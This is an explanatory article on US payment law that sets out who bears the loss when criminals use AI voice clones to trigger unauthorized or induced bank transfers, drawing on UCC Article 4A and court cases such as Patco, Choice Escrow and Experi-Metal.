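# Who bears the loss when AI impersonation authorizes a payment?

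## How does a cloned voice get a payment made?

Voice cloning uses artificial intelligence to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. Criminals use the result, a voice clone, to pose as a company executive, a bank employee or a relative and take money from other people's bank accounts. Impersonation by telephone is an old fraud, but a familiar voice, which people and banks have long accepted as some proof of who is speaking, may now be fake. The criminal usually disappears with the money. Under payment law, the loss then falls on the payer, the payer's bank, the recipient's bank or, more rarely, a phone company, an online platform or the company behind the cloning tool.

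### The path of a payment

A bank transfer is a chain of instructions. Suppose a company owes a supplier $200,000. Someone at the company orders the payment by phone, online or in a branch. The payer's bank, which holds the company's account, checks that the order comes from its customer and that the account can cover it. It then debits the account and sends its own order through a payment network. For large, urgent payments in the United States, that network is often Fedwire. The Federal Reserve explains that a bank using Fedwire instructs a Reserve Bank to debit the bank's own account there and credit another bank's account. That other bank, the payee's bank, then credits the supplier.

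An impostor can get a payment made without breaking into any of these systems. The deception has to work only once, on whoever gives the order or checks it, because every step after the first runs just as it would for a genuine payment.

Taking the money back is much harder than sending it. The Federal Reserve calls Fedwire transfers "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed", and the Richmond Fed describes transfers on FedNow, a newer instant-payment service, as final and irrevocable too. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs wire transfers and most business bank transfers, offers the payer little more help. *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), New York's version as published by the New York State Senate, lets a payer cancel an order as of right only if the notice gives the payer's bank a reasonable chance to act before it accepts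 the order, which in practice means before it sends the money on. After that, the bank has to agree unless a payment network rule lets the payer cancel without its consent. Even then, the cancellation has no effect unless the payer's bank also cancels the order it sent down the chain.

Once the payee's bank has accepted it, a payment can be canceled only if nobody authorized the order or if a sender's mistake produced a duplicate, an excessive amount or a payment to someone with no right to it. A deceived payer might qualify under that last ground. But the payee's bank would normally still have to consent, and it could then recover from its own customer only what the law of mistake and restitution allows, which is little help if the account is empty. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the payer also owes the bank its costs of attempting the cancellation, including attorney's fees.

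Recovery depends on speed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before it moves again. In 2025, the team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The frozen money equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 that year, in just over a million complaints.

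One of the team's cases shows where the money can go. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions, apparently from a title company, and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was the victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The team intervened in time, and the account was frozen. A month later a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the wire, and the Oregon bank was able to recall it.

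An account holder who passes stolen money along like this is a money mule. Mules typically send the funds overseas or withdraw them as cash, according to the Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance, and each transfer makes the money harder to trace. Some don't know they are moving stolen money. They can still face prosecution and liability for victims' losses, according to the *Public Service Alert* from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's inspector general. Few mules are likely to have $200,000 to give back.

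The people behind the mules are harder to catch. FBI officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that a single report often contains too little information to identify a suspect, involves a fairly small sum and may lead to a criminal group abroad (*Payment Scams*, 2024). A local prosecutor told GAO that victims often hear that law enforcement lacks the resources to investigate. Even when criminals are convicted, victims may not recover all their money. In one set of cases GAO describes, courts sentenced 41 members of a fraud ring and ordered up to $9 million in restitution for losses of at least $30 million.

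### What a voice clone needs

A cloning model learns the general patterns of human speech from many recordings. Given a sample of one person's voice, it can then imitate their pitch, accent and rhythm in words they never spoke. Some tools read typed text aloud in the cloned voice, while others convert a live speaker's voice, which allows an impostor to hold a conversation.

The sample can be short. SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026), a blog essay, puts the minimum at three seconds, about the length of a voicemail greeting. A blog is thin authority for the exact number, but not much hangs on it, since most executives and plenty of private people have put minutes of their speech online. Nor is it hard to get a tool. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, looked at six cloning products in March 2025 and found, as SmarterArticles recounts, that four asked users only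 to tick a box affirming their right to clone the voice. (How well listeners and bank software can spot a clone matters mostly for the legal test of a bank's security checks.)

The cloned voice is only part of the fraud. SmarterArticles retells the case of Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Florida who in 2025 heard what she took to be her daughter crying after a car accident. A man then came on the line as the daughter's lawyer, asked for $15,000 in cash as bail and warned her not to tell her bank what it was for. The voice was needed only to convince her that her daughter was in trouble, and a conventional con artist could do the rest. Brightwell handed the cash to a courier, so there was no bank transfer, and the rules on bank transfers would not have helped her.

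Other parts of the scam are just as ordinary. GAO notes that scammers can falsify the number that appears on the victim's phone, and they often have some personal details about the victim. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes AI mainly as a way to reduce the time and effort that deception takes and to remove human errors that might have alerted the victim.

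### Was the bank fooled, or the customer?

Two frauds that use the same software and the same stolen voice can leave the loss with different people, because the legal difference is who ordered the payment. An unauthorized payment is one that neither the account holder nor anyone acting for the account holder ordered. An induced payment is one that the account holder, or an employee with authority, was deceived into ordering. British sources call this "authorised push payment" fraud, and GAO calls it a fraudulently induced payment.

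GAO gives two examples to distinguish unauthorized payments from authorized ones. If a scammer hacks into a customer's account and sends money out, the payment is unauthorized and the customer may not have to bear the loss. If the scammer persuades the customer to send $1,000 for invented car repairs, the customer authorized the payment, and federal law generally does not require the bank to refund it. These rules apply to consumers. Businesses are covered by Article 4A, which also starts with whether the customer authorized the order, but a business can still have to pay for an order it never gave.

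The law draws the line here because a bank can check whether an order comes from its customer but has much less information about why the customer wants to pay. The problem is that this line ignores how convincing the deception was. A person who hears a perfect copy of her son's voice has legally authorized her payment, just as a person who falls for a clumsy email has.

Four invented cases make the distinction concrete. Each begins with a phone call, and the payee's account belongs to a criminal or a mule.

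| Case | Voice on the phone | Who hears it | Who sends the order | Amount | Kind of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clone of a company's finance director | The company's bank | The impostor | $200,000 | Unauthorized |
| B | Clone of a company's chief executive | A clerk at the company | The clerk, with her own login | $200,000 | Induced |
| C | Clone of the bank's fraud desk | A consumer | The impostor, with a one-time code the consumer read out | $5,000 | Unauthorized |
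| D | Clone of a relative | A consumer | The consumer | $5,000 | Induced |

In Case A only the bank is fooled, and the company learns of the wire when it next checks its balance. In Case B a clerk whose job is to make payments logs in and makes one, so the bank does nothing unusual in processing it. GAO's list of ways scammers now use AI includes both the Case B pattern, in which a cloned executive demands urgent payment to new account details, and the cloned relative of Case D.

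Case C is awkward because the consumer is deceived but does not order the payment. She reads out a one-time code, the short number a bank sends to a customer's phone to confirm a login or a transfer, and the impostor uses it to get into her account. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes how this happens. The caller claims to be from the bank, perhaps reporting suspicious transactions, and obtains the login details and the code. The criminal then resets the password, locking the owner out, and quickly wires the money to other accounts, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets. The FBI put account takeover losses for 2025 at $359.7 million. The fraud does not require AI. Few customers know what anyone on their bank's fraud desk sounds like, so a cloned voice adds less here than in the other three cases, though it does let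 one criminal make many convincing calls.

### How much money is involved

The FBI's report on 2025, published in April 2026, was the first in the series to count AI-related complaints separately, as PYMNTS noted in *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026). There were 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the $893 million.

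Most of this money has little to do with Cases A to D. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and they often use fake endorsements and long text conversations. The categories closest to those cases are much smaller. Businesses filed 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to divert a payment. They reported losses of $30.3 million, or about $224,000 per complaint, roughly the size of Cases A and B. The $30.3 million is about 1% of all losses to business email compromise, which totaled $3.05 billion. Victims of "distress" scams, the type in Case D, reported losing a little over $5 million.

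These figures could be too high or too low. The AI label means only that a complaint mentions AI, so it misses every victim who never suspected AI, which is most likely when the clone is good. The FBI believes many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI was involved, because total losses to those scams exceeded $8 billion. That may be right, but total losses would also exceed AI-labeled losses if most of those scams used no AI. The label can also include complaints with no synthetic content, since someone who lost money in a fund that advertised AI trading would presumably mention AI. It also combines voice clones with chatbot text and fake pictures, so there is no official American figure for losses to voice clones alone.

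GAO found that federal agencies do not sort their fraud figures by the legal distinction between unauthorized and induced payments. The FBI's definition of business email compromise refers to "unauthorized transfer of funds", but GAO treats the same scam as a standard example of an induced payment.

Surveys by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, suggest that less than 3% of people who experience fraud report it to a government body, according to GAO. Estimates of total losses therefore depend heavily on assumptions about who reports. The FTC estimated that consumers lost as much as $137.4 billion to fraud in 2022 if few victims report, whatever the size of their loss, but $20.5 billion if everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. In Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), Associated Press reporters compared $15.9 billion of reported scam losses with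 estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

Corrections for under-reporting add even less for AI fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, of $148.2 billion in online fraud losses for 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The AI estimate looks like the FBI figure scaled up on the assumption that victims of AI fraud under-report at the same rate as other victims, and nobody knows whether they do.

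Companies that sell fraud detection report more dramatic numbers. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, write that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions grew about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025. They name no source for either figure and give no starting level, so a twentyfold rise could mean from five attacks to a hundred. An attack also may not cause a loss, and a firm that installs better detectors will count more attacks even if criminals make no more of them. Goldstein runs a fraud-detection company and Sattar advises it, so both have a commercial interest in the trend. They also acknowledge that many banks still regard deepfake voice fraud as an emerging threat rather than a fully operational one.

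## Who pays in the US when an impostor orders a business transfer?

In Case A, a cloned voice gets a company's bank to wire out $200,000 that the company never ordered. The bank acted honestly, but if the money is gone, either the bank or the company has to bear the loss. Under the Eleventh Circuit's *Chavez v. Mercantil Commercebank, N.A.* (2012), a federal appeals decision applying Florida law, the payer's bank ordinarily bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer. The bank can shift the loss to the customer by showing either that the customer authorized the order or that the bank followed a suitable security procedure in good faith, though the customer can sometimes then shift it back.

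These rules come from Article 4A, which every state has adopted in some form, according to EPCOR, a payments trade association. It covers Fedwire, its private counterpart CHIPS, and business payments through the automated clearing house, the batch network that many companies use to pay suppliers. States number the sections slightly differently, so the uniform text's 4A-202(b) is 4-A-202(2) in New York and 670.202(2) in Florida. The drafters wrote official comments explaining their choices, which don't bind judges but carry a lot of weight with them. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 251* (1996) contains both the uniform text and the comments.

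### Did the customer authorize the order?

Under Section 4A-202(a), an order is the customer's own if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under the law of agency, which decides when one person's acts count as another's. The bank has to show that one of these applies. A finance director with power to move money binds her company when she orders a wire, but a criminal who sounds like her does not. *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025) gives New York's wording.

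The drafters give an example that fits Case A well, in which a bank acts on a letter that appears to carry a company officer's signature. The company owes nothing unless the signature was genuine and the officer had authority, or unless the company's own conduct prevents it from denying the order. That could happen if the company knew someone was falsely claiming to act for it, could easily have warned the bank, and kept quiet. The company in Case A did nothing of the kind, and a voice on the phone gives the bank no better claim than a forged signature.

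(In Case B the clerk really did have authority, which usually settles the matter against the company.)

Banks would lose nearly every case of this type if agency law were the only test. The drafters thought agency law was unsuited to payments in which a bank employee sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who sent it, so they gave banks another way to charge the customer.

### Did the bank follow a procedure the customer had agreed to?

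Under section 4A-202(b), an unauthorized order still counts as the customer's if three conditions hold. The bank and the customer must have agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, and that procedure must have been commercially reasonable. The bank must also have accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any limits the customer had set, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved payees.

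The statute expressly requires the bank to prove good faith and compliance. It is less explicit about who must show that the procedure was reasonable, because a judge decides that as a question of law, using factors listed in the statute. *Bank Frauds and Fallout* (2026), by the law firm Baird Holm, puts that burden on the bank too. This fits *Chavez*, where the judges treated all of section 4A-202(b) as the bank's defense. In practice both sides bring experts, as they did in the Eleventh Circuit's *Rodriguez v. Branch Banking & Trust Company* (2022), a suit by a Venezuelan family that lost about $850,000 to impostors. The appeals judges sent the case back partly because the trial judge had relied on the bank's expert without mentioning the family's.

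Banks have lost cases over whether the customer "agreed" to a security procedure. Roger Chavez had chosen an option that required only his signature on written orders he delivered in person. In February 2008, someone claiming to be him walked into a Florida branch with an order for $329,500. Staff checked an identity document and the signature, and two officers approved the wire. These checks didn't protect the bank, because the Eleventh Circuit held that they were not part of the agreed procedure. The contract said only that the bank "may" use other checks. The agreed procedure required Chavez to sign but didn't require the bank to verify anything. Under Article 4A, even comparing signatures is not enough by itself to count as a security procedure.

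The bank could still argue that the man in the branch was Chavez or someone acting for him, although its cameras were not working that day and nobody had copied the document. One of the three judges dissented. He read the clause as an agreement to whatever extra checks the bank chose, and noted that Chavez had turned down two options that used passcodes and test keys. The majority pointed out that banks could avoid the problem with a clause letting them select any commercially reasonable procedure.

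The rule that only agreed procedures count can hurt customers as well. In May 2025 a person posing as a Fifth Third Bank fraud officer obtained login details and administrative access from Hegira Health. Someone then changed the company's settings so that a wire needed one approval instead of two, and the bank processed 14 wires, worth about $2.09 million, to payees who shared one Miami address. Hegira argued that the bank's fraud-scoring software should have caught them. A federal judge in Michigan dismissed the suit in July 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026). Hegira had not identified any procedure the parties had agreed to, and the bank's own monitoring did not count as one.

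That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Chavez*. If the parties had no agreed procedure, section 4A-202(b) gives the bank no defense, and the bank should have to refund an unauthorized order. The court may have ruled as it did because Hegira's complaint focused on what the bank's software should have done. But if other courts follow the ruling, a customer will have to identify the agreed procedure in its complaint, even though the statute makes the bank prove that it followed one.

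A bank can also follow every agreed step and still fail to act in good faith, which Article 4A defines as honesty plus the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. In 2011 another Michigan judge ruled against Comerica Bank after a phishing email fooled the financial controller of its customer Experi-Metal. He said a bank dealing fairly "would have detected and/or stopped the fraudulent wire activity earlier", according to Finextra's *ACH liability up for grabs as court finds against bank*. So monitoring that the customer never agreed to may still matter as evidence of fair dealing.

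Since June 3, 2026, New York law has required the bank to prove that it complied with "the bank's obligations under the security procedure". The earlier wording was "the security procedure". On a natural reading, the bank does not have to prove that the customer met its own obligations under the procedure.

### Where did the criminal get the means to beat the procedure?

A bank that proves all this can usually keep the money, but the customer has one more defense under section 4A-203. According to the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the company must prove that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by anyone it had ever entrusted with duties over payment orders or the security procedure. It must also rule out anyone who gained access to its transmitting facilities, or who obtained, from a source the company controlled, information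 that helped breach the procedure. It makes no difference how the criminal obtained the information or whether the company was at fault, so a company whose passcode was stolen by a skilled hacker is in the same position as one that left it written on a note.

The drafters reasoned that a criminal who beats a sound procedure must know its codes, and that codes can leak only from the customer or the bank. The bank is responsible for bad procedures because it chooses which ones to offer, and the customer is responsible for leaks on its side because it supervises its own staff and guards its own codes. A voice does not fit this scheme neatly because it was never a secret, and it is harder to say whether a recording that anyone can download is a source the company "controls".

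It is hard to prove that something did not leak when only the thief knows whether it did. The drafters wrote that large thefts would always lead to a criminal inquiry and an internal one at the bank, and that the customer could use the evidence from both. That may be true of a $20 million wire, but it looks optimistic for a $200,000 one, given what GAO heard about investigators' heavy workloads.

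In *Rodriguez*, a bank employee changed the email address on a family's ten accounts to a fraudulent one in July 2016. A caller then answered two security questions correctly, and forms sent from the new address carried signatures that matched the bank's records. Before the first wire, of $100,000, the bank called back, but it dialed the number newly associated with the account, and a woman who answered gave the customer's name. If the family can prove that the breach came from inside the bank, section 4A-203 would put the loss on the bank even if the procedure was reasonable. The appeals court left these questions to the trial judge.

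### What does the bank refund, and how long does the customer have?

Section 4A-204 (in New York, the New York State Senate's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report*) requires a bank that cannot charge the customer to refund the payment, with interest from the day it took the money to the day it returns it. The section does not provide compensation for lost business or attorney's fees. The parties can agree on the interest rate or leave it to a payment network's rule. Otherwise, the rate for each day is the average federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, divided by 360.

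The customer must take ordinary care to spot the unauthorized order and must report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the debit. A customer that misses this deadline loses only the interest on its refund. The drafters say they intended this penalty to make customers watch their accounts, not to shift the loss itself.

Under section 4A-505, a customer who does not object within one year of receiving notice of the order loses the right to a refund (New York's version is in New York State Senate, *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account*, 2014).

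Banks have tried to shorten the one-year notice period by contract. The bank in *Rodriguez* relied on a clause requiring notice within 30 days of the account statement. It argued that Article 4A lets parties vary any rule the statute doesn't expressly protect, and that section 4A-505 isn't protected. The Eleventh Circuit called this a fair argument but rejected it. If banks could shorten the year, they could cut it to a day, and the duty to refund, which the statute does protect, would be worth very little. New York's highest court had reached the same conclusion in 2005, in a dispute over two wires totaling $600,000 that the Southern District of New York had first considered in *Regatos v. North Fork Bank* (2003). It reasoned that a shorter period would weaken the bank's incentive to create and follow good procedures.

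Under the statute, a contract can move more of the loss onto the bank, or split it, but it cannot remove the bank's burden of proof, its duty to refund or the customer's defense under section 4A-203. Older versions of the statute require a written agreement before the bank takes on extra risk, while newer ones, such as the New Hampshire General Court's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, accept any "record", which includes an electronic one. The contract can also set what counts as a reasonable time to report, though this affects only the interest. The bank does have freedom in writing the security procedure. A customer who turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to bear the risk of a weaker one generally bears the resulting loss.

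### Case A with a good procedure and with a poor one

Suppose the company and its bank have agreed that anyone ordering a wire by phone must give a PIN, and that the bank must then call back the finance director's office number on file. A cloned voice alone will not pass these checks. So the criminal first phones the finance director's assistant, posing as the bank's technical staff, and talks him into revealing the PIN and forwarding the office line for an hour. The criminal then calls the bank and gives the correct PIN, and the bank's callback reaches the criminal, who answers in the cloned voice.

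The company did not authorize this wire. But the bank produces the contract, the recording of the call and its log of the callback, and the judge finds the security procedure commercially reasonable for this company. The company then has to show that the breach did not come from its side, and it can't, because its own assistant gave away the PIN. The bank does not have to refund the $200,000 it debited, and the company is left with a claim against a criminal it cannot find.

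Now suppose the agreed procedure requires only the company's account number and address, both of which appear on its invoices. The criminal needs a cloned voice and an old invoice. The judge finds that this was not a commercially reasonable procedure, so the bank cannot treat the order as the company's. The company doesn't have to prove where the criminal got the information, so it recovers the $200,000 from the bank even though the information came from its own invoice. If the bank refunds the money 90 days after the debit, and the federal funds rate has averaged 4%, it also owes interest of $200,000 × 0.04 ÷ 360 × 90, or $2,000. The bank can pursue the mule, but the drafters conceded that such claims may not be worth much.

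Small changes to the facts move the whole sum from one side to the other:

| Version of Case A | What decides it | Company gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Good procedure, bank follows it, PIN leaks from the company | Company cannot meet its burden under 4A-203 | Nothing |
| Good procedure, bank follows it, company proves a bank employee sold the PIN and redirected the callback | Company meets its burden under 4A-203 | $200,000 and interest |
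| Good procedure, but the bank skips the callback | Bank cannot prove compliance under 4A-202(b) | $200,000 and interest |
| Poor procedure, bank follows it | Procedure not commercially reasonable under 4A-202(b) | $200,000 and interest |
| Poor procedure, company objects six months after notice of the debit | 90-day limit in 4A-204 | $200,000, without interest for the period before it objected |
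| Poor procedure, company objects 13 months after notice | One-year limit in 4A-505 | Nothing |

### Why the drafters wanted predictable losses

Article 4A does not divide the loss according to fault unless the parties agreed in advance to share it. This is partly because, as the drafters observed, a bank might charge a few dollars to move many millions, and the fee hardly changed with the amount. When they wrote, Fedwire and CHIPS together carried more than $1 trillion a day. A bank that charges $25 per wire and absorbs every $200,000 theft would lose all its fee income if one wire in 8,000 were fraudulent. If each theft were $20 million, one in 800,000 would be enough.

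Before Article 4A, judges settled these disputes by borrowing from the law of checks or from general principles, and the outcome was uncertain. The drafters chose detailed rules so that banks and businesses could predict their risks, insure against them, adjust their procedures and set prices. They also wanted to give banks a reason to offer good procedures without making them "insurers against fraud".

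The drafters got only some of the certainty they wanted. The rules on refunds and deadlines are mechanical, but the largest sums depend on whether a procedure was commercially reasonable, a flexible standard that a judge applies after the theft. The drafters made this a question of law partly to reduce the uncertainty, expecting that procedures would become standardized across the industry and that rulings on them would be more predictable.

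### Why negligence claims usually fail

Judges usually dismiss negligence claims against banks by companies that lose under these rules. The drafters of Article 4A described it as the "exclusive means" of settling rights and liabilities in the situations it covers, and they ruled out using other law to create inconsistent duties. *Small World, Big Schemes* (Hytken, Peterson and Taylor, 2026), a survey for litigators, describes a customer's suit against JPMorgan Chase for failing to warn of a likely fraud. A New York federal judge dismissed the negligence claim in 2025 because checking a payment order is part of the mechanics of a wire transfer.

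Contract and consumer-protection claims often fail as well. The Texas Bankers Association's *Bad Apples* describes an orchard business that sued its bank over unauthorized transfers and lost every claim, including breach of contract, negligence and deceptive practices. The University at Buffalo School of Law's *Bank Liability for Fraudulent Wire Transfers* explains that under New York law, the customer may not be able to sue separately for breach of contract, though the contract can still be evidence of whether the security procedure was reasonable.

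The protection in section 4A-202(b) would mean little if a jury could still find a bank negligent after it had followed a reasonable procedure in good faith. Excluding negligence also limits banks' defenses, so a bank that skipped the callback cannot defend itself by arguing that the company was careless with its PIN. In *Shapiro v. Wells Fargo* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit noted that the rules on forged and altered checks aim to put the loss on whoever was best placed to prevent the fraud, whereas under Article 4A it is irrelevant whether the payer was negligent in issuing an order.

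Claims about what a bank did before or after the transfer have a better chance, though it is uncertain which ones courts will allow. Hytken and colleagues describe two 2025 rulings from the same Texas federal district that reached different results. One let a customer sue over the bank's failure to prevent unauthorized access and to train its staff, and the other held that Article 4A displaced the negligence claims. In *Approved Mortgage Corporation v. Truist Bank* (2024), a third party had secretly altered the instructions for two wires. The Seventh Circuit revived a claim against the payee's bank for letting its account holder withdraw the money as cashier's checks despite signs of suspicious activity, according to *Bank's Blind Eye*, Spotts's summary for bankers. The court held that Article 4A did not cover the withdrawal because the transfer was already complete.

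The company in Case A might therefore have a claim if the payee's bank let the mule empty the account after a warning. It would still have to show that the payee's bank owed it a duty, and it usually has no relationship with that bank. *Avoid Wire Fraud Losses* (Zinsner and Flint, 2021) says that few cases fall outside Article 4A, and that even those can fail on causation or standing. The law on duty is still unsettled. An Illinois appellate court has held that Fifth Third Bank owed a duty of care to a non-customer, and the ABA Banking Journal reported in September 2026 that the American Bankers Association had asked the state's supreme court to reverse the ruling.

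## What makes a bank's security procedure "commercially reasonable"?

In Case A, the bank keeps the $200,000 only if a judge finds that its security procedure was commercially reasonable. Section 4A-202(c) tells the judge to consider four things, which appear in the New York State Senate's text as:

- the wishes that the customer expressed to the bank
- the customer's circumstances, as far as the bank knew them, including the size, type and frequency of its usual payments
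- the other security procedures that the bank offered
- the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use

The section does not assign weights to these factors or require any particular technology. Elsewhere, Article 4A gives codes, encryption and callbacks as examples of what a procedure may include, as the University at Buffalo School of Law notes, but a bank does not have to use any of them.

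The drafters set the standard fairly low. They wrote in their comments that a procedure need only be reasonable for the particular customer and the particular bank, not the best available.

The judge considers only the customer circumstances that the bank knew about. A company that is about to start making much larger payments should therefore tell its bank. But the bank's records already show how much the customer usually sends, how often and to whom, so the bank can rarely claim not to know this.

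### When the customer refuses a better procedure

The law also treats a weaker procedure as commercially reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing one the bank offered that was commercially reasonable for that customer. The customer must have expressly agreed in writing to be bound by any order, authorized or not, that the bank accepts in compliance with the chosen procedure.

The written waiver does not protect the bank if the procedure the customer refused was itself inadequate. A bank also cannot rely on a waiver in its standard terms without offering a better procedure, because section 4A-202 generally bars the parties from changing these rights by agreement.

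### Patco: the procedure fails

Patco Construction, a small property developer and contractor in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. It sent the payroll on Fridays from the same office computers, and the largest payment it made this way was $36,634.74. In May 2009 criminals logged in with an employee's ID, password and answers to her security questions. Over seven days they ordered six payments, totaling $588,851.26, to people Patco had never paid. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving a loss of $345,444.43.

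In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit examined how Patco's bank, Ocean Bank, had set up its software. The software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, based on details such as the computer, its location and the amount. A score above 750 triggered the security questions. The bank could also set a dollar amount above which the questions appeared automatically, and in June 2008 it lowered that amount from $100,000 to $1.

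From then on, Patco had to answer its security questions every time it made a payment. This gave criminals many more chances to capture the answers with a keylogger, a malicious program that records what a user types. It also made the risk scores useless, because a high score only triggered questions that the customer already had to answer. Patco's ordinary payments scored between 10 and 214, and the first fraudulent one scored 790. Bank staff were not reading the scores and did not call Patco.

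The court compared this with what other banks were doing. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients using the same product reviewed transactions by hand or had some other additional safeguard. Many New England community banks were giving business customers tokens, small devices that generate one-time passwords, and Ocean Bank's parent company had used them since at least January 2008. Ocean Bank also knew the danger because it had already experienced at least two similar frauds. The judges criticized the $1 threshold as a "one-size-fits-all" rule that ignored what the bank knew about Patco. They stressed that the failures together, not any single one, made the procedure unreasonable.

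The trial judge had found the same procedure reasonable on largely undisputed facts, so the rulings are less predictable than the drafters of Article 4A hoped. The appeal did not get Patco its money back, because the First Circuit returned the case to the trial court. It left open whether a customer has any duties when the bank's procedure is unreasonable. The judges thought that Article 4A "does not appear to be a one-way street", but the only customer duty they identified was to report unauthorized orders, which affects only the interest on a refund. They also suggested that the parties consider settling.

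### Choice Escrow: the customer declines

Choice Escrow and Land Title held buyers' money for real estate sales in Missouri and wired it to sellers at closing. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered passwords, software that recognized each employee's computer, daily limits on wires, and dual control. Dual control required a second employee to log in and approve each payment. Choice declined the daily limits and dual control, and signed a waiver acknowledging the risks of going without dual control.

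In November 2009, after hearing about a phishing scam, Choice asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank said it could not block only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. Choice's director of business development declined because one colleague was often in the office alone. In March 2010, a criminal used a virus to obtain an employee's password and imitate her computer, then wired $440,000 to Cyprus.

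The customer, Choice, lost in the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). The judges accepted that passwords and computer recognition might no longer have been enough by 2010, because criminals had learned to imitate a customer's computer. But the bank had also offered dual control, which would have forced the criminal to steal a second employee's login.

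The judges were not persuaded that Choice's staffing problem made dual control unsuitable. The colleague who was often alone was not one of the two employees authorized to send wires, so she could not have sent one with or without dual control. The two approvals could happen hours apart, Choice usually knew its closing dates in advance, and it could have authorized more people. The court also revived the bank's claim for attorney's fees, so Choice risked having to pay those on top of the $440,000.

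Choice also argued that the computer-recognition software was not an agreed procedure because no contract mentioned it. The judges inferred an agreement because customers had to register for the software to use the bank's online service. That ruling is more favorable to the bank than *Chavez*, where the Florida bank's extra checks did not count because the contract allowed but did not require them.

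Choice argued more broadly that every reasonable procedure needs a person to look for unusual payments. The court disagreed, reading "size, type, and frequency" as factors for a judge to consider when assessing the procedure, not for a bank to consider when processing each order. A BancorpSouth executive had testified that reviewing every wire would be impracticable for a bank with roughly 400,000 checking customers.

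This is hard to reconcile with *Patco*, where the bank lost partly because nobody looked at unusual payments. But the evidence differed: Patco's expert described what other banks did, whereas Choice's expert said only that reviewing payments could be effective, and conceded that dual control could be a reasonable procedure. Ocean Bank, the bank in *Patco*, also had risk scores that it ignored. A bank that buys fraud-scoring software and neglects it may therefore do worse in court than one that never bought it, which gives banks a reason not to buy it. That incentive should weaken as such software becomes common, since a judge could then count its absence against the bank.

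### Experi-Metal: the bank fails on good faith

Experi-Metal, a Michigan maker of metal parts, logged in to Comerica's online banking with a user ID, a PIN and a token code that changed every 60 seconds. In January 2009, Experi-Metal's controller followed a link in a phishing email and typed his login details into a fake website. A criminal then sent more than 90 wires totaling $1.9 million over about six and a half hours, many of them to Russia and Estonia. Comerica recovered all but $561,399.

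In 2010 a judge in the Eastern District of Michigan held in *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank* that Comerica's token procedure was commercially reasonable because Experi-Metal had agreed to that in its contract. He gave no weight to Experi-Metal's expert, reasoning that outside evidence could not contradict clear contract terms.

That reasoning looks weak. Under section 4A-202(c), the judge decides reasonableness from the four factors, and the parties generally cannot vary the section by agreement. A clause in the bank's standard form may be some evidence of the customer's wishes, but it should not settle the question. Patco's contract provided that use of its password authenticated every transaction, but the First Circuit still examined what the bank had done. Banks continue to use such clauses. The NewsLINK Group (2025), a trade publisher, advises them to have customers acknowledge in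 the account agreement that the procedures are commercially reasonable. It suggests that this acknowledgment, combined with strong wording on liability, will typically leave the customer with the loss from a phishing attack.

Comerica also invoked the rule about refused procedures, because Experi-Metal had turned down an option that required a second person to approve wires. The judge rejected this argument too, because he regarded the second approval as an optional feature within a procedure and because the bank had offered it years earlier, when it used a different technology. The Eighth Circuit later counted this kind of approval, known as dual control, as a security procedure in its own right. Even so, a bank that changes its system would be wise to repeat the offer and get any new refusal in writing.

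Comerica still had to prove that it had accepted the orders in good faith, and it failed to do so at trial in 2011. Nobody doubted its employees' honesty, so the dispute was about whether the bank had met reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The two accounts from which Experi-Metal could send wires online had held about $546,000 that morning. To keep sending wires, the criminal moved $5 million out of a savings account that normally had a zero balance, and Comerica allowed the overdraft. The bank also knew that criminals were sending phishing emails to its customers.

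JPMorgan Chase alerted Comerica to suspicious wires at about 11:30 a.m., and by noon Experi-Metal had confirmed that it had sent none. Comerica disabled the company's logins at 12:25 p.m., but this did not log out the criminal, who kept ordering wires until shortly after 2 p.m. Comerica recovered all but $49,300 of the money sent in that last stretch. The rest of the loss, about $512,000, came from earlier wires, so the bank's clumsy response mattered less than its failure to notice the fraud that morning.

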